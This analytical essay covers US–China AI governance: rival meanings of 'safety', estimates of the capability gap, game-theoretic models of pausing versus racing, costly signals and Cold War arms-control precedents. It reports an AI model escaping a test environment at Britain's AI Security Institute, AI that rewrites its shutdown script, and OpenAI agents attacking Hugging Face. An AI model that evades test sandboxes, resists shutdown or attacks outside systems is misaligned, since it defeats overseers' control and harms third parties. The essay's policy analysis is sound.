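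The charge of hypocrisy fits Biden's promises better than Trump's diplomacy. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. An administration that opposes binding rules both at home and abroad is not being hypocritical, though its policy may have other faults. It would be inconsistent if it asked China to accept mandatory tests that American companies could refuse.

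The June 2026 order is nonetheless some evidence of real concern. In Paris only sixteen months earlier, Vance had dismissed worries about safety, and the order's classified process can do little to impress foreigners. The process may also serve American advantage, since its results could help the United States attack other countries' networks as well as defend its own.

### When "safety" means political control

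On paper, China is stricter than the United States, because a company must file a model with the CAC before it can legally launch it. In 2025, Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, examined what such models have to pass and concluded that Western researchers had mistaken shared words for shared aims. His examples included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us."

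The CAC standard that took effect in November 2025 covers 31 risks, and violations of the party's "core socialist values" come first. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly. Colville found sample questions written partly by a body that helped draft the standard. They treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible extremism. The ambiguity of *anquan* makes it easy to call all of this "safety".

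Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Those from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's recommended some but added government-sponsored ones. When he asked Zhipu's chatbot about democratisation in Taiwan, it denied that any such process existed. Three chatbots are a small sample, but their answers suggest the political requirements have an effect.

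Ten of the 17 companies that signed the December 2024 commitments had contributed to the standard, so Colville thinks it is a fair guide to what they meant by "safety". Some safety researchers count the use of AI to help authoritarian governments manipulate public opinion among the catastrophic risks. Colville objects that, if they are right, a regulator who enforces the standard is creating one of the dangers that others want to prevent.

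The Chinese documents also name technical hazards that have nothing to do with censorship. A model that rewrites its own shutdown script or helps a terrorist make a pathogen is a problem for any government, whatever its politics. An engineer in London or San Francisco can recognise such cases in TC260's descriptions without sharing the party's values. The party's wish for control may even make its concern more credible because, as Sheehan and Singer point out, AI that escaped human control would also escape the party's control.

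The reply is convincing about what Chinese officials fear, but less so about what they enforce. The technical hazards appear mostly in guidance, while Colville's evidence comes from a test that companies must pass. In August 2026 researchers said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got around a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, the kind of behaviour that TC260 warned about a month later. American models have done the same, so the incident doesn't show that Chinese companies are unusually careless. It does suggest that a Chinese company can meet the political requirements and still release a model with this technical problem.

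Foreign negotiators can deal with the difficulty by avoiding the word "safety" where they can. An agreement to test whether models resist shutdown would leave little room for political content, whereas an agreement to recognise each other's "safety assessments" could commit an American regulator to accepting the CAC's questions about Taiwan.

### Whose AI a government fears

A government's conduct at home also suggests whose AI it fears. Rules that make its own developers prepare for loss of control suggest that it worries about its own systems. A warning about foreign systems need not reflect that worry. In the essay he published the day after Amodei's, Chen Yixin named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as possible threats to China's critical infrastructure. He could believe this and still be content for Chinese companies to build similar models.

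Each government's aims in an agreement would depend on whose AI its officials fear. If they mainly fear an accident in one of their own laboratories, they have a reason to be careful even when their rival is not. If they mainly fear the rival's models, they would most like the rival to slow down alone. Many officials probably have both fears. They might prefer a joint slowdown to a race, accept some safety rules at home, and still try to write an agreement that put most of the burden of caution on the other country. That would be consistent with their domestic record.

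Weak rules at home are just as hard to interpret. TC260 puts innovation first, and Trump's officials say the United States cannot slow down because China will not. A government with weak rules may be unafraid of its own AI, or it may be afraid but expect the other country to take advantage of any delay.

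## Who would gain from the rules proposed

People can work out who would gain from a rule without knowing why anyone proposed it. A limit on training, for example, narrows or widens the gap in AI between two countries whether its author fears AI or only wants to win.

### Four ways to slow down

Suppose the leading country's best model scores 100 on an index of ability, the following country's best model scores 95, and both countries gain 15 points a year. The lead is then four months, the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present score. The starting scores are invented, but the rate of gain is realistic. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

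| Rule | Effect on the gap | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries halve their speed | It stays at 5 points, but now equals 8 months | The leader, in time |
| Neither country may go above 100 | The follower draws level in 4 months | The follower |
| Only the leader halves its speed | The follower draws level after 8 months | The follower |
| Both halve their speed, and a lack of chips halves the follower's speed again | It grows by 3.75 points a year | The leader |

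The joint slowdown applies equally to both countries, but it doubles the time the follower needs to close a 5-point gap. If that gap lets the leader break into the follower's networks, the leader gains because it has twice as long to do so, but neither country gains if only the size of the gap matters.

An essay in July 2026 made a real proposal of this kind, calling for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said companies should be open about everything except their model weights, so that outsiders could check on them. This openness would help the follower in a way the table leaves out, because a company that reveals its training methods teaches them to its competitors.

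In much of the quarrel of September 2026, the two sides were objecting to different rules. Speaker Johnson was describing a moratorium in which the leading country slows alone, and he was right that this would let China get ahead. The Global Times was right to complain of containment, since it was describing a slowdown combined with a shortage of chips, which is close to what Amodei wanted.

A leader that slows down alone can do so only until its rivals catch up. If it has a four-month lead and works at half speed, it makes four months' progress in eight months. By then it has delayed its work by four months and lost its lead. As Bauschard points out, Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead. On his terms, then, how long American companies could wait depends on how far ahead they are.

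### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to fourteen months since 2023, and by seven months on average. The newest models in that comparison date from December 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published in late November 2026, reports a later Epoch estimate that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, covers only hacking ability. It puts two leading Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025.

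Other figures make the gap look very small. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June. The state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October.

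Percentages and months measure different things. In the invented example, a 5% gap equals a four-month gap, and a joint slowdown doubles the months without changing the percentage. A percentage gap also shrinks when a test is too easy to separate good models. In tests by CAISI, the American government's testing centre, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on a set of hard science questions and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

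The choice of tests can matter even more. V4 Pro did about as well as American models released two months earlier on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but it was eight months behind on CAISI's tests. CAISI is part of the US government, which is a party to the dispute, but it committed to its list of tests in advance and did not pick them for their results.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 performs unevenly across tasks. The Decoder reports that it came first in a ranking of code for web pages but solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in a mathematics test on which some American models came close to 90%. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated that it was about a month and a half behind the US frontier on an index weighted towards coding and office-style tasks, and about five months behind on Epoch's broader index. In a simulated cyberattack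 with 32 steps, it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Estimates of the American lead also depend on when they are made. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the day after Kimi K3 came out. Two months later, the model had dropped from third place to ninth in one ranking as newer American models overtook it, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Rankings of published models also leave out those that companies have not released. scaling01 suspects that American laboratories had stronger unreleased models, in which case the published scores understate their lead.

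Most of these measures also show how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. Another approach is to estimate how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. In scaling01's projection, Chinese developers would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about eleven months after its release in April 2026.

A reasonable estimate of the US lead over China in late 2026 is about six months, since most of the broad measures fall between four and eight months. Amodei wants an extra year or two, but a six-month lead allows only six months of delay. He therefore needs either China's agreement or a longer lead, which helps explain why he asks for both talks and chip controls.

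David Sacks drew the lesson from Kimi K3 that the United States could not risk slowing down through excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. A short lead is a good reason for the leader not to slow down alone, but a joint slowdown would preserve even a short lead, so Sacks's argument is a poor reason to refuse one.

### Whether fear or chips would make the follower stop

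A country may accept a rule that worsens its position if the rule also makes a disaster less likely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this choice mathematically. Most of the researchers work at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and two belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all economically relevant work). The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

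In the model, two states each decide whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence. Racing makes a state faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of what it has built. The outcome depends on four parameters:

- the capability gap, which sets the leader's chance of winning when both states behave alike
- the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 (second place is as good as first) to 1 (the loser gets nothing)
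- the cost of losing control, which falls on both states and may exceed the value of winning
- technological uncertainty, or doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence and what it would take.

Roussel and colleagues describe four possible worlds. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, each would pause if it could count on the other to do the same, as in Jervis's Stag Hunt. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it.

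Aditya Sinha, a columnist in The New Indian Express, calls Amodei's essay "a Subversion document", since it assumes that China will not stop. He says the model's own finding is that Subversion ends when the follower's perceived cost of catastrophe rises, not when its chip supply falls. The paper does not put it that way, but it gives a formula that anyone can use to check the claim. If the leader pauses, the follower will pause too once the cost of losing control, *C*, is at least

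*C* = *W* / (1 − *s*) × (1 − *e*^(−(1 − *s*)/*σ*)) × *P* − 1

Here *W* is the winner's advantage, *s* is the 0.85 chance that a racing winner keeps control, *σ* is the uncertainty and *P* is the leader's chance of winning when both behave alike. Chips affect this calculation only through the capability gap. A follower with fewer chips falls further behind, which raises both *P* and the cost at which the follower would agree to pause.

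The table applies the paper's formulas to three gaps, with *W* set to 1 and *σ* to 0.1. A cost of 2 means losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

| Capability gap | Cost at which the follower would join a pause | Cost at which the leader would pause even if the follower raced | Chance that a racing follower beats a pausing leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 82% |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 62% |
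| 0.2 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 38% |

Suppose the cost is 2. With no gap, both states would pause if each trusted the other (Trust). With a gap of 0.1, the follower races whatever the leader does, so the leader races too (Preemption). With a gap of 0.2, the leader feels safe enough to pause, but the follower still races (Subversion). Taking chips away from the follower widens the gap without giving the follower a reason to stop racing.

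So Sinha is right about what would make the follower pause, and he could have gone further, because in this model a shortage of chips makes the follower less willing to pause. But he leaves out that a wider gap makes a racing follower less likely to win, as the last column shows. At a gap of 0.5, its chance is about 3%. How dangerous Chinese leaders think AI is should therefore matter most to someone who wants China to join a pause, but there is good reason to care about chips if one expects China to race anyway, as Amodei fears. The third column also supports Amodei's belief that a secure lead gives the leader room to be careful.

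The claim about perceived cost goes beyond the model, because Roussel and colleagues use a single cost for both states and leave differing beliefs to later work. A more frightened follower would plausibly be more willing to pause, since each state chooses by its own payoffs, but they did not test this. Their evidence that fear is growing is also mostly Western, including polls of Americans and Biden's revoked executive order. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a moralweights essay based on the paper, they concede that the major powers still seem to think racing is worth the risk.

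The winner's advantage deserves as much attention as either fear or chips. Sinha observes that Trump's "whoever wins AI, wins" puts this advantage at its maximum. If the advantage fell from 1 to 0.7 at a gap of 0.1, the cost at which the follower would join a pause would drop from 2.8 to 1.7. American officials therefore give China a reason to race when they tell it that second place will be worthless.

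A rival model suggests that fear of disaster may not slow a race at all. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) considers a race that has already begun, in which each player expects the other to continue. If the leader's AI goes wrong, the follower suffers equally whether it waited or not, so the disaster, however large, doesn't affect the follower's choice. That leaves only the prize, which gives the follower a reason to move faster.

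The two models give different results because they rest on different assumptions about the other player. The follower's caution can prevent a disaster if the leader is pausing too, but does little good if the leader will deploy its system regardless. After Trump rejected a slowdown, Chinese officials had more reason to think as Tan's players do. But Tan agrees with Roussel and colleagues that a better second prize would help, and proposes that the winner share its gains.

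### Rules about standards and open models

Many proposals have little to do with speed. One can see who would gain from them by asking who already complies, who sells compliant products, and who would lose access to something.

A ban on publishing the weights of the most capable models would suit OpenAI, Google and Anthropic better than Moonshot and DeepSeek. The three American companies already keep the weights of their most capable models secret, and they could expect new customers. But not all American companies would benefit. Chatham House notes that Nvidia has released an open model and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has asked for fewer American barriers to open models.

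The users of open models would lose most. At advertised prices, a long run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Users could also no longer keep their data on their own machines. Some safety researchers, including a team at AISI, would lose too because they need to examine the weights.

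The ban would still have a real safety purpose, because developers cannot monitor or withdraw an open model. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and it completed the whole simulated break-in in one of ten attempts.

A different design could keep part of the safety benefit while burdening Chinese companies less. A rule might let developers publish weights six months after a closed model first reached the same level of capability. Defenders would have half a year to prepare. A Chinese developer already six months behind would hardly have to wait, though its wait would grow as it caught up.

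A requirement to publish model weights would favor Chinese developers. Most of the leading ones already publish theirs, while Anthropic would have to release the weights of models it now sells access to. China's Global AI Governance Initiative (GAIGI) encourages open models but does not require them.

It is harder to say who would gain from a rule that every advanced model must pass an approved test before release. Sinha argues that such a rule would lock in the ranking companies hold when it takes effect. He cites the economist George Stigler, who held that industries generally acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. Every developer, large or small, would also pay the same fixed cost for testing. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three frontier champions in the United States and a changing field of dozens of contenders in China.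 Many more developers would therefore pay this cost in China than in the United States, and it would burden the smaller Chinese laboratories most.

The threshold for testing could reverse this. If only models stronger than any yet released needed approval, only the leader would have to wait at first, and the follower would gain, as it would if the leader slowed down alone. Chinese companies would also gain if WAICO's members adopted tests that Chinese models already passed.

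Some American companies have objected to American rules for the same reason Chinese companies might. According to The New Indian Express, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI called Trump in August 2026 and stopped a plan for an industry regulator, arguing that it would entrench the top three laboratories. Sinha also points out that for a third-place country such as India, every measure meant to slow China slows everyone else.

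Someone who gains from a rule may still believe in it. A company may keep its weights secret because it thinks open weights are dangerous or because it wants to charge for access, and a ban on open weights would benefit it equally in either case.

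## Whether a proposal can reveal its author's motives

The benefits of a rule do not reveal its author's motive, so a rival has to judge the motive by what the author gives up. Scholars of international relations call a statement "cheap talk" if its author gives up about the same amount whether or not it is sincere. They call an act a "costly signal" if a state with hostile aims would have to give up too much to imitate it.

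An act can be expensive without being a costly signal in this sense. Xi's offer of 5,000 training places at the launch of WAICO will cost China money, but a government that wanted only influence abroad would pay for them as willingly as one that wanted safer AI. So a rival learns little about China's motives from the expense.

### Sunk costs, tied hands and risky concessions

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can make others believe them. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. They can also tie their hands by making a public commitment that voters or other domestic audiences will punish them for breaking.

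A government that left a large data centre idle to show restraint would be sinking a cost. A president who promised on television that no American model would go on sale before it passed inspection would be tying his hands, because opponents could replay the promise if he broke it. Scholars often say democratic leaders can tie their hands more easily, since people are free to criticise them. But a promise binds only the leader who makes it. Trump had never promised to keep Biden's order on AI safety, so he could revoke it without breaking his word.

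In Fearon's mathematical model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, although he acknowledged that this does not seem to hold everywhere in practice. He was writing mostly about leaders who want a rival to believe they will fight. A country proposing an AI safety agreement has to convince its rival of nearly the opposite, that it will not take advantage of the agreement. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) applied costly signals to that problem, and Kydd developed the theory in his 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*.

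In Kydd's theory, a government reassures its rival by making a concession that would hurt if the rival exploited it. Two trustworthy governments can reassure each other this way if such governments are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation.

Suppose a sincere government values a lasting agreement at 8, while an opportunist expects to gain 5 by winning its rival's trust and then cheating. Both would make a concession that meant giving up 3, so the rival would learn nothing from it. Only the sincere government would give up 6, and neither would give up 9. A concession therefore reveals sincerity only if the loss is greater than what an opportunist expects to gain by cheating but less than what the agreement is worth to a sincere government.

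Some scholars doubt that governments can find such concessions, because they think states have to assume the worst about each other. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found that signals affected participants in the direction it predicts. This is encouraging, but the participants were not responsible for a country's safety.

### How much a proposal should change a rival's mind

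Bayes' rule is a formula for revising an estimate in the light of new evidence. Imagine an official, in either capital, who thinks there is a 0.3 probability that the rival government is sincere, meaning that it wants safer AI and would keep an agreement. Otherwise it is an opportunist that would sign and then cheat. If a sincere rival would take a certain step with probability *a* and an opportunist would take it with probability *b*, then after seeing the step the official should put the probability of sincerity at

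0.3*a* / (0.3*a* + 0.7*b*)

A government sincerely concerned about safety and one seeking advantage are both likely to make a proposal that demands little of them. Suppose a foreign official thinks there is a 30% chance that the government making such a proposal is sincere. If a sincere government would make it 90% of the time and an advantage-seeking one 80% of the time, the official's estimate rises to only about 33%. If the government instead takes a step that requires a major sacrifice, which a sincere government would take 60% of the time and an advantage-seeking one 10% of the time, the estimate rises from 30% to 72%.

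Suppose cooperating gains 4 if the rival is sincere and loses 6 if it is an opportunist, while refusing changes nothing. If *p* is the probability that the rival is sincere, the average gain from cooperating is 4*p* − 6(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 0.6.

| What the rival does | *a* (if sincere) | *b* (if an opportunist) | New estimate of sincerity | Average result of cooperating |
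|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a cheap proposal | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.33 | −2.7 |
| Makes no proposal | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.18 | −4.2 |
| Takes a costly step | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.72 | +1.2 |
| Takes no costly step | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.16 | −4.4 |

An official can also learn from a rival's failure to make a safety proposal. With these numbers, a government loses more trust by making none than it would gain by making one. This is one reason for a government to keep issuing statements even if hardly anyone believes them.

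Repeating a proposal that is easy to make adds very little evidence about its author's motives. Eleven such proposals would raise the official's probability above 0.6 if each were independent evidence, but a government that makes one will usually make the next for the same reasons. China supported a UN institution for AI in October 2023, and MIRI records that it called again in July 2025 for "a widely recognized safety governance framework". An American who had discounted the earlier call had no reason to give the later one more weight.

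Two careful officials can also see the same costly step and disagree about what to do. An official whose estimate started at 0.3 should now cooperate, but one who started below 0.2 should still refuse, because the step would not raise that estimate to the 0.6 needed to cooperate. The more suspicious official may have taken the evidence into account and still refuse.

Sometimes the official can cooperate without learning anything more about the rival. If inspection or a smaller agreement cut the possible loss from 6 to 1, cooperating would be worthwhile whenever *p* was above 0.2, so the original estimate of 0.3 would be high enough.

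The model has only two kinds of government, so it leaves out officials who fear AI and also want an advantage. It uses "sincere" to mean both fearing AI and intending to comply, but a government may be truly frightened of AI and still intend to cheat. It also sets the payoff from refusing at zero. If refusing led to a dangerous race with a payoff of −2, cooperating would be the better choice at any *p* above 0.4.

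The probabilities can change too. An opportunist who discovers that a step requiring sacrifice wins trust has a new reason to take it. If *b*, the probability that an opportunist takes the step, rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the same step would raise the estimated probability of sincerity only to 0.34. Governments also change. A Chinese official's judgement of Biden's sincerity in 2024, however accurate, was of little use a year later, when Biden was no longer president.

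All the numbers are invented. In practice, *b* is the hardest to estimate. When people argue about whether a Chinese law or an American pause shows good faith, they are often disagreeing about how readily an opportunist would have done the same.

### Why people discount an adversary's offer

Real people weigh evidence less neatly than the official in the example. They tend to think less of an offer because an adversary made it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. In the 1980s the psychologist Constance Stillinger and her colleagues asked pedestrians in the United States about a plan for drastic nuclear cuts by both superpowers. They described the same plan to everyone but credited it to different authors.

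| Supposed author | Share who thought the plan favoured the United States or was even-handed |
|---|---|
| President Ronald Reagan | 90% |
| Unnamed policy analysts | 80% |
| The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev | 44% |

Most of the difference came from distrust of Gorbachev, since the analysts' version did nearly as well as Reagan's. Some of that distrust may have been reasonable. A pedestrian cannot easily work out what an arms treaty would do, so the other side's support for it is a clue about its effects. *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010), a paper on Israeli attitudes to a two-state solution, makes this point about people who are unsure what a proposal is worth. An official with expert staff has less excuse for judging a proposal by its author.

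*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) reports studies that used real texts from a conflict the participants were living through. In one study, Israeli Jews read a peace plan written by Israelis, and those who thought it came from the Palestinians rated it lower than those who thought it came from their own government. In another, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when the researchers attributed it to the "other side".

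Some people also distrusted their own government. Jewish hawks thought a proposal credited to a dovish Israeli government was relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, while Jewish doves did not. Trump's supporters may be judging what Amodei says in a similar way.

Maoz and colleagues also examined whether people interpret a proposal's terms differently depending on who offers it. This could easily happen with AI proposals. An American who reads the phrase "human control" may picture a censor at the internet regulator if the document is Chinese, but an off switch if it comes from a laboratory in San Francisco.

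An offer can lose some of its appeal even when no foreign enemy is involved. Stillinger and the psychologist Lee Ross describe a dispute at Stanford University over selling its South African assets. Students rated the possible plans, including the one the university eventually chose, more highly while they were still hypothetical. If people react to AI proposals this way, a government that offers a limit its rival has long demanded may find that the rival now wants it less.

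People also judge a proposal by how their opponents react to it. In an experiment described in *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction to*, Israeli Jews read a news report about a concession that Israel had offered. They viewed the concession more favourably if they read that the Palestinians had rejected it than if they read that the Palestinians had accepted it. The Global Times's denunciation of Amodei's essay may therefore have made American readers view the essay slightly more favourably.

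But an opponent's approval does not always reduce support for a proposal. *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* found that Israelis' support for a deal did not fall merely because Palestinians favoured it. A likely reason is that both sides have to carry out a peace agreement, so people want one the other side can accept. A joint slowdown in AI would also need both governments' consent, since a government that hated the terms would have reason to evade them.

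The way negotiations are described can also affect whether people accept a settlement. *Concessions for concessions' sake* describes an experiment in which Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza all evaluated the same settlement. Their approval depended strongly on whether the researchers presented it as a negotiating defeat for the Israelis or for the Palestinians. Leaders who want their public to accept an AI agreement therefore have a reason to boast about beating the other side, and the other side's public will hear the boasting too.

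No survey experiment published between 2024 and 2026 appears to have told some people that an AI agreement had a Chinese sponsor and others that the same agreement had an American one. The size of reactive devaluation for AI is therefore unknown, though the conditions for it exist. In surveys on AI governance, people in both countries trust their own government most and the rival government least.

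An older American survey varied the message rather than the sponsor. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, reported it in 2019 in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Most messages about competition with China had little effect on people's preferences, but one about the risks of an arms race led to a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. This suggests that a warning can sometimes change minds, but it does not show whether the same warning would work if it came from Beijing.

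### Dulles and the Soviet concessions

Holsti (1962), in *The belief system and national images*, studied the public statements of John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959. Holsti recorded how hostile, strong and successful Dulles thought the Soviet Union was, and how good or bad he thought it was overall. When Dulles saw less hostility, he tended to see weakness or failure as well, and his overall opinion hardly changed.

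In 1956, for example, the Soviet government announced it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. Dulles suggested that the Soviet economy needed the workers, and did not welcome the cut as a sign of peaceful intentions. He told reporters he would rather have the men doing guard duty than making atomic bombs.

Dulles thought that a hostile but weak Soviet Union would make concessions as readily as a friendly one. In Bayes' rule, that makes *a* and *b* equal, so he could learn nothing about Soviet intentions from a concession. He may have been right about particular cases, because governments short of money do cut their armies. His mistake was having an explanation ready for almost anything Soviet leaders did.

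Ullrich's *American Perceptions of Destalinisation* gives a somewhat kinder account. Eisenhower and Dulles did change their view of the Soviet Union and its ideology, but it took them until 1956, three years after Stalin's death. If so, Dulles could learn, but slowly. Three years would be a very long delay in AI, where a six-month lead counts as large.

The Chinese experts who interpreted both "slow down" and "no moratorium" as containment reasoned much as Dulles did. An American can reason the same way about China by treating its open models as an attack on American companies and any restriction on those models as proof that the openness was a trick.

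Ordinary Americans seem to lean the same way. Kim (2022), in *Quick on the Draw*, ran a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans and found a negativity bias. Respondents took another state's aggressive acts as evidence of deep hostility but were sceptical of its conciliatory ones. A government that has made one threat may therefore need more than one concession of the same size to undo the damage. Kim did not test whether people in China respond the same way.

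### Pauses and outside evaluators at American companies

Anthropic gave up some competitive advantage when it decided to postpone the first stage of training for its next model. The delay of at least six weeks uses up about a quarter of a six-month lead over Chinese developers, and rivals in California can also use the time. But Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, and a reputation for caution might have helped it with investors and regulators. A company that cared only about its reputation could have made the same decision, though a shorter or vaguer delay would have helped its reputation almost as much.

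People in Beijing also cannot see most of what a company gives up when it delays a training run for safety. They can read the announcement and later check when the model comes out, but they cannot tell whether the company would otherwise have trained it sooner. A company that was short of chips, or had found a fault in its software, could postpone its work and call the delay a safety measure.

A Chinese official who fully believed Anthropic would learn only that the company is afraid of what it is building, not that it wishes China well. Amodei has said he wants the American lead to grow, and a short delay at his own company is consistent with that goal.

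OpenAI also paused some of its training in 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. This is good evidence that the company thought something had gone wrong. It is weaker evidence of a general willingness to hold back, because a company also has legal and commercial reasons to pause after such an attack. Its chips may also have been busy with other work during the pause, in which case the company gave up less than it appeared to.

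Anthropic promised to give embedded outside evaluators access much like an employee's. This arrangement is closer to what Fearon meant by tying hands. The company gives up some secrecy, and the evaluators can contradict what it says about its safety record. If it later removed them, they could tell people, and customers and politicians would want to know why. The arrangement would be much more uncomfortable for a company with something to hide.

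The arrangement can reassure only people who trust the evaluators. An American senator might trust an independent American testing group, but a Chinese official has no obvious reason to, especially if the group also works with the American government. Anthropic could make the signal easier for Chinese officials to check by letting the evaluators publish their findings, or by including evaluators from countries that both governments trust, but either step would expose more of the company's secrets.

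A company's behaviour is also a poor guide to its government's intentions. Anthropic delayed its training although the president had rejected a slowdown, so the delay is almost no evidence of what Washington would do. Jervis observed that people tend to see an adversary's actions as more centrally planned than they are. A Chinese reader may therefore take Amodei's essay as a statement of American policy, and an American may assume that the Communist Party is behind every new model from DeepSeek.

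A company's caution can still matter to a foreign government without revealing anything about the company's own government. If Beijing mainly fears that an American model will escape and damage Chinese networks, a careful laboratory makes China safer whatever Trump intends. But the laboratory's care does not reassure Beijing if it mainly fears that the United States will use its lead to coerce China.

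### China's domestic rules and reports of accidents

Chinese regulators act for the state, so their decisions are better evidence about their government than Anthropic's decisions are about the US government. Foreigners can also read the published rules and see when products go on sale.

Beijing probably gave up something it values when it adopted these rules. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that China's AI+ plan, which promotes the use of AI across the economy, describes the technology as "a powerful engine of economic development". It adds that artificial general intelligence, or AI that could match people at nearly all intellectual work, matters less to leading Chinese developers than to American ones. If that is right, China made a real sacrifice by delaying chatbots in 2023, but it would give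 up less than the United States by promising to stay away from superintelligence.

But a government concerned only with political control would also have delayed the chatbots. In the formula, *a* and *b* are both high, so an American should conclude that Beijing will accept economic losses to control what chatbots say, but can infer very little about whether it fears rogue AI.

Domestic measures can win trust abroad when they deal with something that foreigners fear. In 1958 the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, cracked down on Egyptian communists, which encouraged American officials, who were worried about communism, to mend relations with him. Few Americans worry that Chinese chatbots will discuss Taiwan too freely, so Chinese controls on such speech probably do little to win their trust.

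The risk a government takes by sharing data about AI accidents depends on what it reports. If Washington sent Beijing an account of the attack on Hugging Face, it would give away little, because newspapers had already covered the attack. Reporting a failure that nobody outside one laboratory knew about would carry the kind of risk Kydd had in mind, because it would be embarrassing and might show the other side how to cause the same failure in other models.

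A government that receives a report on AI accidents can't see what the other side left out, but it can compare the report with accidents it has discovered for itself. Trust can grow if the other side regularly reports failures before anyone else finds them, but the exchange has little value if it reports only what has already leaked.

So far, the clearest signals the United States and China have sent each other by accepting losses have been signals of rivalry. American chip controls cost American companies sales in a very large market, and Beijing can see that Washington has accepted the loss. China has likewise accepted less computing power for its own developers by avoiding Nvidia's H200. An official in either capital can reasonably conclude that the other government is willing to accept losses for independence or a lead. Neither government has yet accepted losses as visibly for a shared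 limit on AI.

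## What Cold War arms-control offers show about mixed motives

The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms agreements while each was trying to gain an advantage over the other. Their record helps test whether an offer made partly for that reason can still lead to an agreement that works.

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control as "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that make war less likely, less violent or less expensive to prepare for. They thought enemies could cooperate in this way without becoming friends first. Two governments that would each like to defeat the other may still both want to avoid an accidental war, and they can work together to prevent one.

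John Spanier and Joseph Nogee took a more cynical view in *The Politics of Disarmament* (1962), arguing that American and Soviet disarmament plans contained a "joker", a clause that the other side had to refuse. The government making the offer could then look peaceful, blame its rival for the failure and keep its weapons. Such an offer is cheap talk even if it promises to destroy every bomb, because the government making it never expects to have to keep the promise.

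### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

In June 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs. Its representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, the financier Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and would license and inspect the rest (*The Baruch Plan*, Atomic Archive, 1946). Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Baruch said nobody would have faith in a treaty that merely outlawed the bomb. He also wanted to stop the great powers from using their UN veto to protect a country that broke the rules.

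The Soviet Union objected largely to the order of these steps. The authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium as one of its first tasks, so the Soviet Union would have to reveal its resources while the United States was still making bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since the Americans could see what the Soviets had and then abandon the process, having given up very little. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, made the same criticism at the time, saying that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue.

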